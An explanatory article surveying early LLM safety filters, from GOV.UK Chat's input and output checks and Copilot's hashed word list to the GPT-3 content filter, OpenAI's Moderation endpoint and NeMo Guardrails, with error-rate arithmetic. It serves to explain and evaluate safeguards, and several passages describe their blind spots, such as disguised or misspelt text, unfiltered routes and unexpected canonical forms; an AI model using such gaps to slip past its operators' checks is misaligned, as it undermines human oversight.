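# The first generation of LLM safety controls: gateway filters, central content rules and pattern-based output blocking

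## How a request passes through a filter

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes a reply to whatever text a person gives it. Since 2020, the companies and public bodies that offer such models have placed checks around them. Each check is a separate piece of software that reads the question on the way in or the answer on the way out, compares the text with preset rules, and stops or alters whatever matches. Developers call these checks filters, safeguards or guardrails, more or less interchangeably. *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, a survey by Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), defines a guardrail broadly as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs and outputs and determines whether some enforcement action should follow. The earliest controls were static filters, a narrower kind of check that applies a rule set before the request arrives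 and considers only the text it is checking.

"First generation" is a loose, informal label for these controls, applied in hindsight. Papers tend to start a new generation with their own system. The subtitle of *OneShield* (2025) announces "the Next Generation of LLM Guardrails". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses "last-generation systems" to mean ones that examine a model's answers in isolation, which can be much more elaborate than a word list. The older controls are still in use. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, by Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, counts basic keyword filters among the usual guardrails. The three work for a company that sells AI governance, so they have a reason to emphasize the shortcomings of filters, but little reason to exaggerate how common filters are.

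### One question, there and back

Filtering is easiest in a prompt-response system, where a person sends text, the model returns text, and nothing else happens until the person acts. Agents, in which a model runs other software in a loop, are harder to filter. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, is a prompt-response system. Its team has documented how it works in unusual detail, chiefly in the Government Digital Service's October 2025 transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*.

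Suppose a driver opens the government's app and types "How do I tax my car?" Before any model reads the question, an input filter searches it for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers using regular expressions, which are formulas that each describe a set of strings. If the filter finds any, the software rejects the question and notifies the driver. The team's developer notes, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, describe another input check, in which an LLM reads the question and fails it if it looks like an attempt to bypass the system's restrictions. The driver's question passes both checks and moves on to the next stage.

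The model call comes next. An LLM first sorts the question by type, for example as a greeting, a request for advice, or something that published guidance can answer (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). The software then searches an index of about 100,000 government web pages for passages close in meaning to the question, and the LLM writes an answer from them.

Before the driver sees that answer, another LLM call, the output filter, checks it against a numbered set of rules against such things as personal data, advice on anything illegal, and political rhetoric. The filter returns "False" if the answer is acceptable, or "True" followed by the numbers of the rules it broke. An answer that passes goes to the driver's phone with links to the pages it draws on. According to a design note, *Output guardrails* (2024), the team added this last step after testers posing as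 hostile users exposed problems that the team did not think it could fix by rewording the model's instructions.

Commercial filters follow the same order. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a product from Amazon's cloud business that other companies can put around a model of their choice. If a question fails the input check, the user gets a prepared message and the company pays only for that check. If the answer fails, the company pays for both checks and for generating the blocked answer. Catching what it can at the input therefore saves the company money, apart from any safety benefit. A company with many applications may also put the filters on one shared server, called a gateway, instead of building them into each application.

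### The path as a formula

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, give a compact notation for a filtered model. Let x be the prompt, M the model and G the output filter. In simplified form, the user receives

y' = G(M(x)).

The model, M, samples its answer, y, from a probability distribution over possible answers, so the same question can produce an acceptable answer one time and a forbidden one the next. In its simplest form, the filter, G, returns y if the answer passes and nothing if it does not.

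This covers the output only. To add the input filter, call it F, and let r be a prepared reply. Then

y' = r, if F stops x;

y' = G(M(F(x))), if F lets x through, either unchanged or with parts of it masked.

G takes only the answer as its argument, so a model's reply of "Yes, that is safe" passes or fails on those four words, whatever the question was. Some filters take the question and answer together, such as Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that Dong and colleagues describe. But these filters still take only text as input. The formula does not include who is asking, what that person intends or what happens to the answer afterwards, except where the text contains this information.

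### What a match sets off

The matching rule and the action that follows a match are separate settings, so the same rule can have a harsh consequence in one application and none in another.

Blocking is the bluntest action a filter can take. If a user writes "Has my payment gone through?" and includes a card number, GOV.UK Chat rejects the whole question and does not store it. In Umbraco, a content management system for websites, a block raises a software error, and the surrounding application must determine what to show.

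Most services replace a blocked response with a prepared message. If a bank's assistant drafts a paragraph recommending an investment that the bank is not allowed to recommend, the customer might instead read "I can't help with investment advice". AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists blocking and the prepared message as a single option, since every block comes with one. In 2024, with a pilot approaching, the GOV.UK team chose one general message over a message that named the broken rule.

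Masking replaces only the text that matched. A call centre that summarises its conversations can turn "Jane Doe, jane@example.com, wants a refund" into "{NAME}, {EMAIL}, wants a refund" and keep the request readable. To do this, the filter has to locate the match as well as detect it. Umbraco allows masking with word and pattern checks, but when an LLM judges the text as a whole, there is no position to mask, so the rule falls back to a warning. Machine learning can still support masking when it locates the match, as in Amazon's product, which masks names and addresses with a trained detector. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* (PII stands for personally identifiable information) warns that if the operator has switched on logging of model calls, the log keeps the original, unmasked input.

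The mildest consequence of a match is a log entry, which records what the filter found while the text passes unchanged. For example, a violence filter on its strictest setting might flag "this engine noise is killing me", sent to a garage's chatbot, with low confidence. An operator who reads the log can relax the setting before it blocks a customer's message.

### Two ways of being wrong

A filter can block permitted text (a false positive) or pass forbidden text (a false negative). The card-number rule in GOV.UK Chat can produce both errors.

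The card rule looks for 16 digits with no letters between them. This test is less reliable than the Government Digital Service suggests when it writes that "we can safely conclude that it is a credit or debit card number". If the driver's tax reminder carries a 16-digit reference and the driver includes it in the question, the filter produces a false positive and rejects a legitimate question. Card numbers can also be shorter, since AWS gives their range as 13 to 16 digits. If the driver pastes in a 15-digit card number, the rule produces a false negative, and the number reaches the model unless another pattern matches it. The team expects some personal data to get past this first check and relies on the output filter, which will "very likely" catch it in the answer, but by then the model has already processed it.

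Widening the rule to 13 or more digits would catch that card but also reject more reference numbers. Kumar and colleagues, who work for a guardrail vendor, propose a general hypothesis that any attempt to let less harm through must reduce usefulness or increase wrongful blocks. This is close to a mathematical certainty for moving the threshold of a given filter, but it seems too strong as a claim about all filters, because a better rule can reduce one error without adding to the other. For example, the last digit of nearly every card number is a checksum, and a rule that verified it would let through about nine in ten random 16-digit reference numbers while missing almost no genuine cards. Such a rule is hard to find for "hateful" or "dangerous" content, which has no equivalent of a checksum.

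Each error has a rate. Write π(y) = 1 when the filter accepts an answer and π(y) = 0 when it rejects one. Then

false-negative rate = P(π(y) = 1 | y is harmful);

false-positive rate = P(π(y) = 0 | y is safe).

The false-negative and false-positive rates are both conditional probabilities, so neither depends on how common harmful text is, and this makes them easy to misread. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a test on 2,000 conversation turns, 996 of which should have been blocked. The baseline configuration blocked 747 of those 996 and wrongly blocked 37 of the other 1,004, so its false-negative rate was 25% and its false-positive rate was 3.7%. About 95% of its blocks were correct. A real service would be expected to receive a much smaller share of forbidden requests. If the share were one in a thousand (an invented figure) and the two rates stayed the same, then out of 100,000 requests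 the guardrail would rightly block 75, miss 25 and wrongly block about 3,700, so only about one block in fifty would be correct.

Which error matters more depends on who is using the system. The GOV.UK team wrote in 2024 that it would watch the false-positive rate in particular, because wrongful blocks restrict the service, and that misses were acceptable in a closed pilot. In May 2026 the Government Digital Service announced that it was opening the chatbot to every user of the government's app, so that reason for accepting misses no longer applies.

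### Lists, patterns and classifiers

The simplest static filter is a list of words and phrases. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter that looks for exact matches to up to 10,000 custom entries, each at most three words long. Operators use it to catch profanity and mentions of competitors.

A regular expression matches text by its format, so a single expression can cover every email address or every booking number of a given format. FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, calls such checks "static filters" and describes them as easy to apply to emails, internet domains and company names. People's names are harder to filter because they have no fixed format, and the same name may be common knowledge in one sentence and private in another.

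The third kind is a classifier, a trained model that gives a text a label or a score. If it gives a score, a text y passes when its score S(y) is at most τ, a threshold chosen in advance. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes filters for hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct. The operator sets the strength of each to none, low, medium or high, with separate settings for questions and answers. An LLM that judges text under fixed instructions, as in GOV.UK Chat's output filter, is also a classifier, though it returns a label where others return a number. Many systems combine the kinds. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), which describes a family of video-generating models, uses a keyword list to catch explicitly unsafe words in prompts and an LLM-based check for prompts whose meaning is less clear.

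In the wider usage, a filter is static if it is complete before the request arrives and nothing about the current user or the outcome of the current conversation changes it. This covers a list of 10,000 words, a single formula and a classifier with millions of learned weights and a threshold, even though the classifier can react to wording that nobody listed. *AgentTrust* (2026) uses "static guardrails" more narrowly, for rules that fire on a "surface pattern".

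A static filter can still change over time. AWS updates the models behind its filters without any action by customers, so a text that passes in March may fail in April. Some checks can also give different results for the same text even without an update. *Guardrails Overview*, the documentation for the open-source web publishing system Drupal, labels Drupal's pattern check deterministic and its check through an outside moderation service non-deterministic.

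### Filtering and training

Developers also train models to refuse. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of sample answers to train the model further. In the notation above, such training replaces M with a different model, and a refusal is one of the answers that model gives. A filter does not change M. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, makes the same distinction, noting that an operator can modify a filter without changing the model, whereas training shapes the model's behaviour.

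Burt and colleagues point out that a filter needs no retraining, that engineers can update it independently, and that one set of filters can serve many uses. Some operators have few other options. The GOV.UK team does not train its model, which comes from the AI company Anthropic, but it can rewrite the instructions, choose the source material and add filters. A filter leaves the model as capable of giving the forbidden answer as it was before, so a request that reaches the model by a route without the filter still gets that answer.

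## 2020 and 2021: word lists and the GPT-3 content filter

Word-list matching takes only a few lines of code. The software first normalises the text, usually by putting it in lower case and removing punctuation, so that "Idiots!" and "idiots" become the same string. It then splits the text into words at the spaces. Many filters also reduce each word to its root form, or lemma, so that one entry for "idiot" covers the plural too. Finally, the software looks up each word in the list, and a single match triggers the action the operator has chosen.

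Cruder filters skip the splitting and search the whole text for each entry as a run of letters. Suppose the list contains "ass" and a child types "The class watched two asses eating grass" into a homework chatbot. A substring search finds the entry in "class", "asses" and "grass", so the filter blocks the sentence. Whole-word matching compares the entry with each word, finds no exact match, and lets the sentence through. If the root-form step is on, "asses" becomes "ass" and the filter blocks the sentence again.

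Let L be the list, t the text, and W(t) the set of words left after normalising, splitting and reducing. The two rules are then

substring: block t if any entry of L occurs anywhere in t;

whole word: block t if W(t) ∩ L is not empty.

Software can apply either rule exactly to any text. The errors in the donkey example occur because the list contains spellings, while the operator wanted to stop insults.

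### Copilot's 1,170 hashed terms

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it contained a coded list of 1,170 terms. According to *Banned*, an article from NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, Copilot would not respond to input containing a listed term or generate output containing one.

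GitHub stored the terms as hashes. A hash function turns a string into a number, and the same string always gives the same number. To check a word, the software hashes it and looks for the result among the stored numbers, so it doesn't need a readable list. Anyone who opens Copilot's files sees 1,170 numbers instead of a list of slurs. This hides the terms from a casual reader, but Dolan-Gavitt (2021) recovered them with a program he wrote, *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*.

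Hashing could in principle cause wrongful blocks of its own, because two different strings can have the same hash. In the program, each hash is 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion values. If the function spreads words evenly, an unlisted word would collide with one of the 1,170 entries about once in 3.7 million cases, which is too rare to matter much. The choice of entries mattered far more, since they included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called the approach "really just a list of bad words" and thought that some entries looked more like an effort to avoid embarrassment than to shield users from offensive text. A word like "liberal" is not offensive in itself, but a model might complete a sentence about liberals with something that is. The list can prevent that only by blocking every file in which the word appears.

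Copilot's suggestions stopped without warning. In *Copilot stops working on gender*, an undated discussion on GitHub's community forum, a programmer complained that Copilot shut down on code containing "gender" or "sex", and reported this as a bug because it was unexpected and undocumented. Another, who worked in fashion, replied that age and gender were integral to that industry's data and "entirely apolitical". NYU Tandon's examples include neither word, so the link to the 2021 list is the users' inference, though a plausible one. A silent block is harder for programmers to deal with than a refusal, because they may spend an hour looking for a fault in the editor. GitHub also hears about false positives only from people who have worked out that there was a filter.

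GitHub later described broader checks for Copilot. In *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, Salva, writing as the company's vice-president of product, says that a server between the editor and the model tests each prompt for relevance to programming and for hate speech, sexual content, violence and evidence of self-harm. The server also tests each response and truncates or discards any that fail. Salva does not say whether the tests still include a word list. GitHub's documentation continues to list a content filter on prompts and responses.

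### Banning words while the model writes

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested how much abusive output a word list prevents, using GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier, supplied the toxicity scores. GPT-2 received the first half of each sentence and wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers then counted how often at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or more.

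This measure is severe, since a model that produced toxic text in one of every forty continuations, at the same rate for every prompt, would score about 0.47.

The word filter set the probability of GPT-2 producing any word on a public list of profanity and slurs to zero. The model therefore picks a different word and continues writing, whereas a typical output filter blocks the text after it is finished. The table gives the probability of at least one toxic continuation for GPT-2 alone, for the word filter, and for two methods that require more computation.

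| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Word filter | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Steering by a classifier during writing | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

On non-toxic prompts, the word filter removed about a tenth of the cases, and further training removed about half. Steering appears to have removed even more, but the researchers generated only ten continuations per prompt for it, because each took 14 seconds instead of 0.2. Fewer continuations mean fewer chances of a toxic one, so the last row somewhat understates how often steering produces toxic text.

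The word filter's figures probably also overstate how well it worked. Gehman and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity classifiers rely too heavily on swearwords, so a score should fall when the swearwords disappear, even if the sentence is just as hostile without them. However, a filter that discarded the finished text would also remove any hostility around the listed word, and the study did not test one. Even so, most of what the classifier labelled toxic evidently did not depend on the listed words.

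Nearly half of the non-toxic prompts led GPT-2 to write something toxic at least once in 25 attempts. An input word list would have missed some of these prompts because they were innocuous fragments, containing a phrase such as "full of" but no words on the list.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, got a similar result at Facebook with a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot. They had it continue real Reddit conversations and used a trained classifier to judge its replies. The classifier flagged 10.0% of replies before they banned any words, 9.1% when they banned the words on one list, and 7.9% when they used a different list. They warned that a model could still generate an unsafe response "composed entirely of safe words".

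They also counted how often a word list and the classifier each flagged the replies of other models. On the Reddit conversations, the list flagged 5.7% of GPT-2's replies and 0.1% of those from DialoGPT, another chatbot. The classifier flagged 8.0% of GPT-2's and about a fifth of DialoGPT's. An operator using the word list to choose between them would have picked DialoGPT, which the classifier flagged much more often. Classifiers also make mistakes, but it would take a great many to explain so large a gap.

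Word lists were still in use in 2025, when NVIDIA put one in front of its video-generating models. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* describes how the software uses a lexical database of English to reduce each word of a prompt to its root, compares the results with a hard-coded blocklist, and rejects the entire prompt if it finds a match. NVIDIA calls this the first line of defence. A fine-tuned version of Llama Guard then checks the prompts that get through, and profanity is one of the categories it looks for.

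With a classifier behind it, a word list no longer has to catch everything. Its wrongful blocks still stand, though, because the classifier never sees a prompt that the list has already rejected. Let the miss rates of the two checks be m₁ and m₂, and their false-positive rates f₁ and f₂. If they err independently, then

combined miss rate = m₁m₂;

combined false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂).

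In a hypothetical example, a word list misses 90% of forbidden prompts and wrongly blocks 1% of permitted ones, and the classifier that follows it misses 10% and wrongly blocks 4%. Together they miss 9% and wrongly block about 5%. Adding the list to the classifier reduces misses by one percentage point and raises wrongful blocks by about one point, which is a poor trade if permitted prompts are much more common. The list may still be worth having because it can reject some prompts without running the classifier. NVIDIA's testers examined more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and videos and probed each component separately, but the company's account of the guardrails gives no error rates for the list.

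### One classifier at both ends

Xu and colleagues put more effort into using a trained classifier to label both the user's message and the chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. If it flagged either one, the user got a stock response. One version apologised for not knowing what to say. Another proposed a new topic, drawn at random from 1,087 that the researchers considered safe. The stock response then became part of the conversation history, so the chatbot could carry on naturally from it. In the notation of the previous section, F and G are the same classifier, placed before and after the model.

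To test the arrangement, the researchers used 180 conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each system wrote a reply, and three people judged whether it was acceptable. The unprotected chatbot gave acceptable replies 55% of the time. Adding a classifier from 2019 raised this to 78.2%, and using a newly trained one instead raised it to 87.2%. The best result, 94.4%, came from a classifier also trained on about 5,000 other conversations of this kind.

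A chatbot that changed the subject every time would score close to 100% on this test, so Xu and colleagues separately measured how engaging the systems were. They showed people two conversations and asked which partner they would rather talk to at length. The protected versions did not do significantly worse than the unprotected one. A better reason for caution about the 94.4% is that the training and test conversations were collected by the same procedure, so the classifier was tested on material very like its training data. People trying something new could well get past it more often.

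The experiment also shows roughly how much worse a filter performs when it judges a message without its context. The researchers compared three classifiers of equal size on messages from the provoking conversations, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe messages found. The one not trained on such conversations scored 60.7. Training on single messages from them raised the score to 78.3, and including the earlier turns of the conversation raised it only slightly further, to 80.8. The gain from context might not be as small for other kinds of harm, because this test covered insults and slurs in 14-turn chats, where an unsafe message often looks unsafe by itself.

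Xu and colleagues saw drawbacks in any separate layer. It takes extra computing power, and when a developer releases a model openly, anyone who downloads it can leave the layer out. They therefore also tried training the chatbot itself to produce the stock responses.

### The GPT-3 content filter

OpenAI kept GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, on its own servers and let other companies build applications with it, so it could require them to use a filter. *Applying the content filter*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the requirement that applications use the content filter to prevent completions (the text the model returns) that the filter labelled unsafe. *OpenAI API ドキュメント 日本語訳*, a Japanese translator's bilingual copy of OpenAI's documentation, preserves the filter's instructions.

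The filter was a fine-tuned language model that gave each text one of three labels:

- 0, safe.
- 1, sensitive: the text may touch on a political or religious subject, or on a protected characteristic such as race or nationality.
- 2, unsafe: the text contains profane, prejudiced or hateful language, sexual or similar material, or a harmful portrayal of a group of people.

An application queried the filter much as it would query GPT-3. It sent the text to be checked, followed by a line reading "Label:", and requested a single token, the label, with random sampling turned off. The one-token setting worried a founder in the forum thread who had no technical background and needed answers several sentences long, but the setting applied only to the filter. The application made one call to generate the answer, which could be any length, and another to label it.

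Along with the label came the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so certainty gives 0, a probability of one half gives about −0.693, and less likely outcomes give numbers further below zero. OpenAI told developers to accept a label of 0 or 1 as it stood, and to check a label of 2 against a threshold. Writing p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities of the three labels,

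keep label 2 if ln p₂ ≥ −0.355, that is, if p₂ ≥ e^(−0.355) ≈ 0.701;

otherwise use label 0 or label 1, whichever is more probable.

OpenAI's sample code also kept a weak 2 if the response gave no probability for either 0 or 1, and it treated any token other than the three labels as a 2. *Get warning level of text from GPT-3* (robgon-art, 2021), a copy of the code dated 26 July 2021, uses the same threshold.

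Suppose the probabilities of labels 0, 1 and 2 are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.65. Label 2 is the most likely, but 0.65 is below 0.701, so the text gets label 1 and the application may show it. If p₂ is at least 0.701, the other two probabilities total less than 0.3, so label 2 must be the most likely. Odd cases aside, the procedure is therefore a single threshold on p₂. It has the form S(y) ≤ τ that the previous section gave for classifiers, with S(y) = p₂ and τ = 0.701, except that a text exactly at the threshold counts as unsafe.

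OpenAI built the filter to err on the side of caution and expected more false positives as a result. The threshold worked against this caution by discarding the less confident positives. That may well have been a sensible correction, but the documentation gives no error rates with or without the threshold. Developers could not tell how much unsafe text got through at confidence levels between 0.5 and 0.7, and OpenAI generally advised against choosing a different threshold.

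When a label of 2 stood, OpenAI suggested either telling the user that the application could not return the answer, or generating another from the same prompt in the hope that it would be safer. The second option is friendlier, but it can show users more unsafe answers. Say that, for some prompt, 76% of completions are harmless and pass, 4% are unsafe and pass, and 20% receive a 2 (again, invented figures). An application that refuses after a 2 shows an unsafe answer 4% of the time, while one that keeps generating until something passes does so in 4 cases out of 80, or 5%, because each new attempt gives the filter another chance to miss an unsafe completion.

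### Unsafe by a hair

Osho, in *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output as unsafe*, described on OpenAI's forum using GPT-3 to generate animal names. One completion listed bee, mouse, duck, chicken and other animals, repeated a few of them, and ended with a remark about Japanese. The filter gave it a 2, with a log-probability of −0.35437253, almost exactly at the threshold.

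That number is greater than −0.355, so the list of animals kept its label of 2, unsafe. The filter gave that label a probability of 0.7016, less than a twentieth of a percentage point above the required 0.7012. If the probability had been below the threshold, the list would have received a 0 or a 1 and the developer could have shown it.

Any threshold produces cases like this, and moving it only changes which texts are affected. It is stranger that a list of farm and zoo animals scored anywhere near 0.7. One possible reason is that the list had many line breaks, unusual formatting and repeated words, all of which OpenAI warned in its documentation made the filter more likely to misclassify text. Several of the names, such as "pig" and "cockroach", are also insults. Nobody in the thread established which of these, if any, caused the score.

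The rule also caused confusion. The first person to reply told Osho that −0.35437 was above the threshold, so the text was "good to go", which is backwards. Osho pointed to the sample code, and another participant settled the matter by converting the threshold into a probability of about 70%. With negative logarithms, it is easy to forget that a number nearer zero means higher confidence. An application with the comparison reversed would have shown the texts flagged with the most confidence and held back the doubtful ones.

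A classifier, like a word list, can also flag harmless text because of how a word is spelled. Cosmin, in *Other languages and unsafe completions*, reported that the filter had flagged harmless Romanian text, and suspected the Romanian word for "how", which is spelled like an English obscenity. This was hard for users to check. When Giada, in *How does the content filter work?*, asked whether the filter relied on a blacklist or on sentiment analysis, the reply repeated the three classes and the preference for caution without answering the question. A Copilot user could have learned that a particular term was on the list, but the GPT-3 filter had no list entry to find and produced only a score.

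OpenAI published some of the filter's weaknesses. It performed worse on fiction, poetry and code, and it had no information about events after 2019, so it was unreliable on political or harmful material that depended on recent news. By July 2021, when the copied code appeared, that gap included the entire pandemic up to that point.

Because the rule ran inside each application, every developer had to implement it. In *Content-Filter JS code*, another forum thread, several people rewrote OpenAI's Python example in JavaScript, and their versions behaved differently. One returned only a yes or no, so the application could not tell safe text from sensitive text. Another, after discarding a low-confidence 2, chose label 1 whenever the response gave it a probability, even if label 0 was more likely. That version also returned 404 if the call to the filter failed, so an application that blocked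 only on a 2 would have shown the unchecked text. One participant asked what to do with label 1. OpenAI's instructions said to accept it as the outcome, which left each developer to decide whether to show a sensitive answer. Another participant advised switching to OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, which replaced the content filter and which OpenAI's *Safety best practices* still recommends.

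## 2022 and 2023: written content policies checked before each request

The GPT-3 content filter gave profanity, racial prejudice and sexual material the same label, unsafe, so an application could not treat them differently. In August 2022 OpenAI launched its replacement, the Moderation endpoint. An application sends text to this address on OpenAI's servers and gets back a result for each of several categories. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) announced that developers could use the endpoint for free on anything OpenAI's models generated. It checked for sexual content, hate, violence and the promotion of self-harm, all of which OpenAI's written content policy prohibited.

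People write content policies for other people to read, and software cannot run them as they stand. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) states the target as a function that depends on the policy, p:

f_p(x) = 1, if the text x is harmful under policy p;

f_p(x) = 0, otherwise.

A school's policy and a crime publisher's policy can give different values for the same x. No one can compute f_p directly for a policy about hatred, so an operator has to approximate it by defining the categories, labeling examples, training a classifier, setting a threshold for each category, and attaching a consequence.

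### Hate speech in five steps

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI took five categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) through most of this process. The paper defines hateful content as threats, insults and other abuse aimed at a group, or at its members because they belong to it, and divides the category by severity. Calls for violence and threats are the worst level, followed by derogatory stereotypes. The other two levels, neutral mentions of a group's identity and hate speech quoted in order to comment on it, are acceptable. A newspaper article can therefore quote "[group] are dishonest" to criticise it, even though the sentence itself breaks the rule. The levels also left labellers fewer borderline cases to disagree about.

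The next step was labelling, and most of the difficulty was in finding harmful texts to label. OpenAI found hateful threats in only 0.017% of the user prompts it sampled, or about one in 5,900. Its researchers therefore took a large random sample of customers' traffic, masked the personal information, and scored the texts with the latest version of the classifier. They chose some texts for labelling at random, some from those that scored above a threshold in any category, and some from those that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. Using a partly trained model to help select its own training examples is called active learning.

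To test active learning, Markov and colleagues trained one classifier with it and another with random selection. They started both with 6,000 labelled public examples and added about 2,000 texts from a pool of 500,000 in each of three rounds. About 40% of the texts selected by active learning had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of those selected at random. For hateful threats, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%, which they report as a 22-fold gain. If those percentages cover all three rounds, they represent about forty texts and about two, so the 22-fold figure is very rough, although the gain is clearly large.

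Because hateful content was rare, it was also hard to check the annotators' work. An annotator who marked every prompt as harmless would agree with an auditor on hateful threats more than 99.9% of the time. So for each category, the auditors examined ten texts that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%, and calculated an F1 score from those. They also held regular sessions on cases where annotators and auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions.

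For the third step, training, OpenAI took a small GPT model and replaced its last layer with eight outputs. Five score the main categories, and three score the most severe kinds of sexual content, hate and violence. An early version classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The researchers responded by writing training examples from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which were hateful when the subject was a real group and safe when it was an object such as "black blanket". The classifier learned from these pairs that neither the word "black" nor the insult was enough by itself to make a sentence hateful.

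The researchers measured the effect with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Each threshold gives a precision (the share of flags that are correct) and a recall (the share of undesired texts found), and the area summarises all these pairs in one number. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that ranks texts at random scores roughly the share of undesired texts in the test set. On OpenAI's own traffic, a classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.417 for hate. Another 69,000 examples, built largely from templates like these, raised the score to 0.551, and 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic raised it to 0.843. Real traffic seems to have helped considerably more than the templates, although the templates fixed a visible fault.

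The fourth and fifth steps are the threshold and the consequence, which are hard to choose separately. Markov and colleagues do not give OpenAI's thresholds, so the following error rates are invented. At OpenAI's rate of 0.017%, a million prompts contain 170 hateful threats. A low threshold that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of other prompts produces 136 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones. A higher threshold that catches half of the threats and wrongly flags 0.01% of other prompts produces 85 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones. If a flag sends the text to a human reviewer, the low threshold may be worth the extra reading. If a flag suspends the user's account, the low threshold would suspend up to a thousand people who had broken no rule.

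The endpoint leaves this last decision to the application. OpenAI suggests that developers use the results to filter content, send a request for review, or act against accounts that keep submitting flagged text. Writing s_c(x) for the score that the text gets in category c, τ_c for the threshold in that category, and C_p for the categories that policy p prohibits, the finished check is

f_p(x) ≈ 1, if s_c(x) ≥ τ_c for at least one c in C_p;

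f_p(x) ≈ 0, otherwise.

### Accuracy by category

OpenAI could not publish test data that contained customers' prompts, so Markov and colleagues reported results on public texts that annotators had labelled under the same definitions. Their baseline was Perspective API, the classifier that supplied the toxicity scores in *RealToxicityPrompts*. Each figure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

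| Category | Perspective API | OpenAI, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Hate | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Violence | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Harassment | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Self-harm | no equivalent | 0.81 |
| Sexual content involving minors | no equivalent | 0.76 |
| Hate with threats or calls for violence | no equivalent | 0.73 |
| Extremely graphic violence | no equivalent | 0.61 |

Perspective's scores for sexual content and harassment are approximate because it has no exact match for either category. The score for random guessing falls as a category becomes rarer, so the lower scores for the severe categories do not necessarily mean that the classifier handles them worse. Of the five main categories, the classifier did worst on harassment, which OpenAI left out of the endpoint at launch while continuing to work on it.

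Markov and colleagues describe several weaknesses in the classifier. The word "gay" could raise a text's hate score, and "her" could raise its sexual score. The template sentences reduced these biases but did not remove them. About 5% of the training texts were in languages other than English, and OpenAI had not yet rigorously tested the classifier on those languages. The classifier was also weaker on misspelt and deliberately disguised text. Much of the data came from American contexts, and the definition of illegal sexual activity mostly followed American law.

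OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* later introduced a replacement based on GPT-4o that accepts images as well as text, covers more kinds of harm, and is more accurate, especially outside English. The endpoint is still free and does not accept audio. Developers can now also get moderation scores in the same request that generates an answer. On text, OpenAI reports an AUPRC of 0.83 for harassment and 0.87 for sexual content involving minors, both well above the 2022 figures. The new model's scores for hate (0.79) and hateful threats (0.71) are slightly lower than in 2022. Labels and test data may have changed in between, so small differences mean little. Still, there is no sign of much progress on hate in English, and the definition of hate may be as much of a problem as the model.

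### Rules about topics

A bank may want its assistant to avoid politics even when a customer's question is polite, and a harm classifier would not flag such a question. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), from the chip company NVIDIA, presents an open-source toolkit that lets developers write rules of this kind. The software sits between the user and the LLM and interprets each message before anything answers it.

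The developer first names a type of request, such as "ask about politics", and lists a few sample questions under it. This name is called a canonical form. The developer then writes a flow, a rule that "ask about politics" is followed by the step "inform cannot answer". When a customer types "Which party would cut my taxes?", the software finds the five sample messages closest in meaning, puts them into a prompt with their canonical forms, and has the LLM name the canonical form of the new message. If the LLM writes "ask about politics", the software follows the flow to "inform cannot answer" and the customer gets a refusal. The LLM can word the refusal, or the developer can supply default text.

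The flow is an exact rule, but whether it applies depends on the LLM's guess, which need not come from the developer's list. If the LLM generates "ask about taxation", a form that nobody defined, no flow applies and the LLM determines the next step by generalising from the flows it has seen. Rebedea and colleagues present this as a strength, since a travel assistant with a flow for bus tickets can work out a similar one for flights. However, a prohibition can also fail to apply whenever the LLM generates an unexpected form. They found that some models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, produced a wide variety of forms, and they recommend accepting similar forms as well as identical ones. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) also links the toolkit's effectiveness closely to the performance of the nearest-neighbour search.

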